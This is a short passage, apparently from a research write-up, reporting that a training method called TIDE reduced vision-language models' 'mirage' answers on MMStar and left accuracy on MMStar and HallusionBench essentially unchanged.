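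TIDE also reduced the mirage rate on MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy stayed at about 56%. On HallusionBench, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within the margin of error. After training, the model declined to answer more often when the image was missing or wrong, but it was no better at answering questions about the correct image.
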